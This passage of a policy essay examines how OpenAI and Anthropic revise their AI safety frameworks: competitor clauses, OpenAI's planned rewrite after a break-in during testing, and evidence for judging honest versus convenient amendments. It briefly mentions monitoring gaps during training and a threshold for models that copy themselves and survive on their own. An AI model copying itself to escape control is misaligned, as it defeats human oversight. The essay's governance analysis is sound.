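That condition can also weaken as more companies rely on it. Suppose one developer releases the weights of a model that can help novices make a biological weapon, so anyone can run it without filters. A second developer could reasonably argue that removing some of its own filters would add little risk, since anyone who wanted such help could already get it. A third could then argue the same. Each change would look small, but together they would leave the public with no well-protected model. The harm would be greater if the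 released model turned out to be less capable than the other two developers' models.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, the evidence it considers includes the risk that other companies' models already pose and the safeguards on those models. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much this evidence counted, so a careless rival could influence a release without OpenAI acknowledging an adjustment.

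There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause. It justified approving Astra by citing the strength of the model's safeguards and did not mention competitors.

### A framework under repair

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin reported that the company thought the framework, most of which she dated to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The 2025 revision changed a good deal, including the list of dangers, but kept the original idea of testing models for dangerous abilities and then requiring safeguards.

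OpenAI plans to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release. Its existing rules are weakest on training. For a model rated High, OpenAI requires security controls during development, but safeguards against misuse only before an outside release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, when those safeguards did not apply.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI told reporters the changes were not solely a response to the break-in. The company described them as part of a wider tightening of standards as its models crossed or approached thresholds it had set years earlier. Both explanations are plausible, and both are reasons for stricter rules, unlike Anthropic's reasons for version 3.

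There were also doubts about who would carry out the new rules. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but the company said the team still existed. Even if OpenAI is right, the dispute shows how little outsiders know about the people responsible for carrying out a framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force. In the meantime, OpenAI has described its new practices in blog posts. In September it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. In November it said that a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release, and that training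 its most capable models without live internet access was the responsible approach.

These practices are stricter than the published framework, so OpenAI could relax them without amending it. The November post is also vaguer about who decides. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, while the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing the safeguards on each covered release. The difference may be loose drafting, and the new framework should resolve it.

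### Telling an honest correction from a convenient one

A company can use the same wording for an honest correction and a convenient one, so outsiders need to know how it arrived at the change. It helps most to know when someone first proposed it. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and a year before the change took effect. Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves its security had to stop eight days before it launched Opus 4, which looks much more convenient. Dated drafts or board minutes would let outsiders confirm both accounts. Even an early proposal doesn't prove good motives, because Anthropic's leaders could already foresee that the commitment would become hard to keep.

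A company that is learning from experience should sometimes tighten its rules as well as loosen them. Anthropic's changelog includes both kinds of change. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, but stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help with state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the one below. Google's 2025 revision of its AI principles, by contrast, removed its entire list of applications it had ruled out.

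Readers also need a reason for each change, and Anthropic did not give one for everything it removed. Version 3 keeps only the higher of two thresholds for automated research. The lower one covered a model able to replace an entry-level researcher, and it would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had reduced the risks of such a model to acceptable levels. GovAI also found that the new policy no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old one had listed as a danger under assessment, and that Anthropic did not explain why. GovAI guessed that the company had come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its skill in such attacks. The company may have had a good reason for the deletion, but the missing explanation matters because its staff were already using Mythos on the day the new policy took effect.

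The most revealing record would be a list, published with each amendment, of pending decisions that would have come out differently under the old wording. If Anthropic had published such a list when it narrowed its definition of a thief, it would have had to say whether Opus 4 met the earlier security standard. An empty list, if independently checked, would be strong evidence that a developer had not changed its commitment for convenience.

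Some of this evidence will come from Anthropic's Risk Reports, each of which the company has promised will describe changes to its Roadmap and any goals it missed. If Anthropic lowers several goals soon after missing them, readers will have good reason to doubt that it kept its promise not to lower goals merely because they proved too hard.

Outside assessors may soon see more of OpenAI's internal work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the company gave METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal models and systems. They can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the staff who do the work. OpenAI's list does not mention drafts of the Preparedness Framework or the Safety Advisory Group's advice, which would show why the rules changed. Those records could still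 come out in court, as Anthropic's emails with the Pentagon did. California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.
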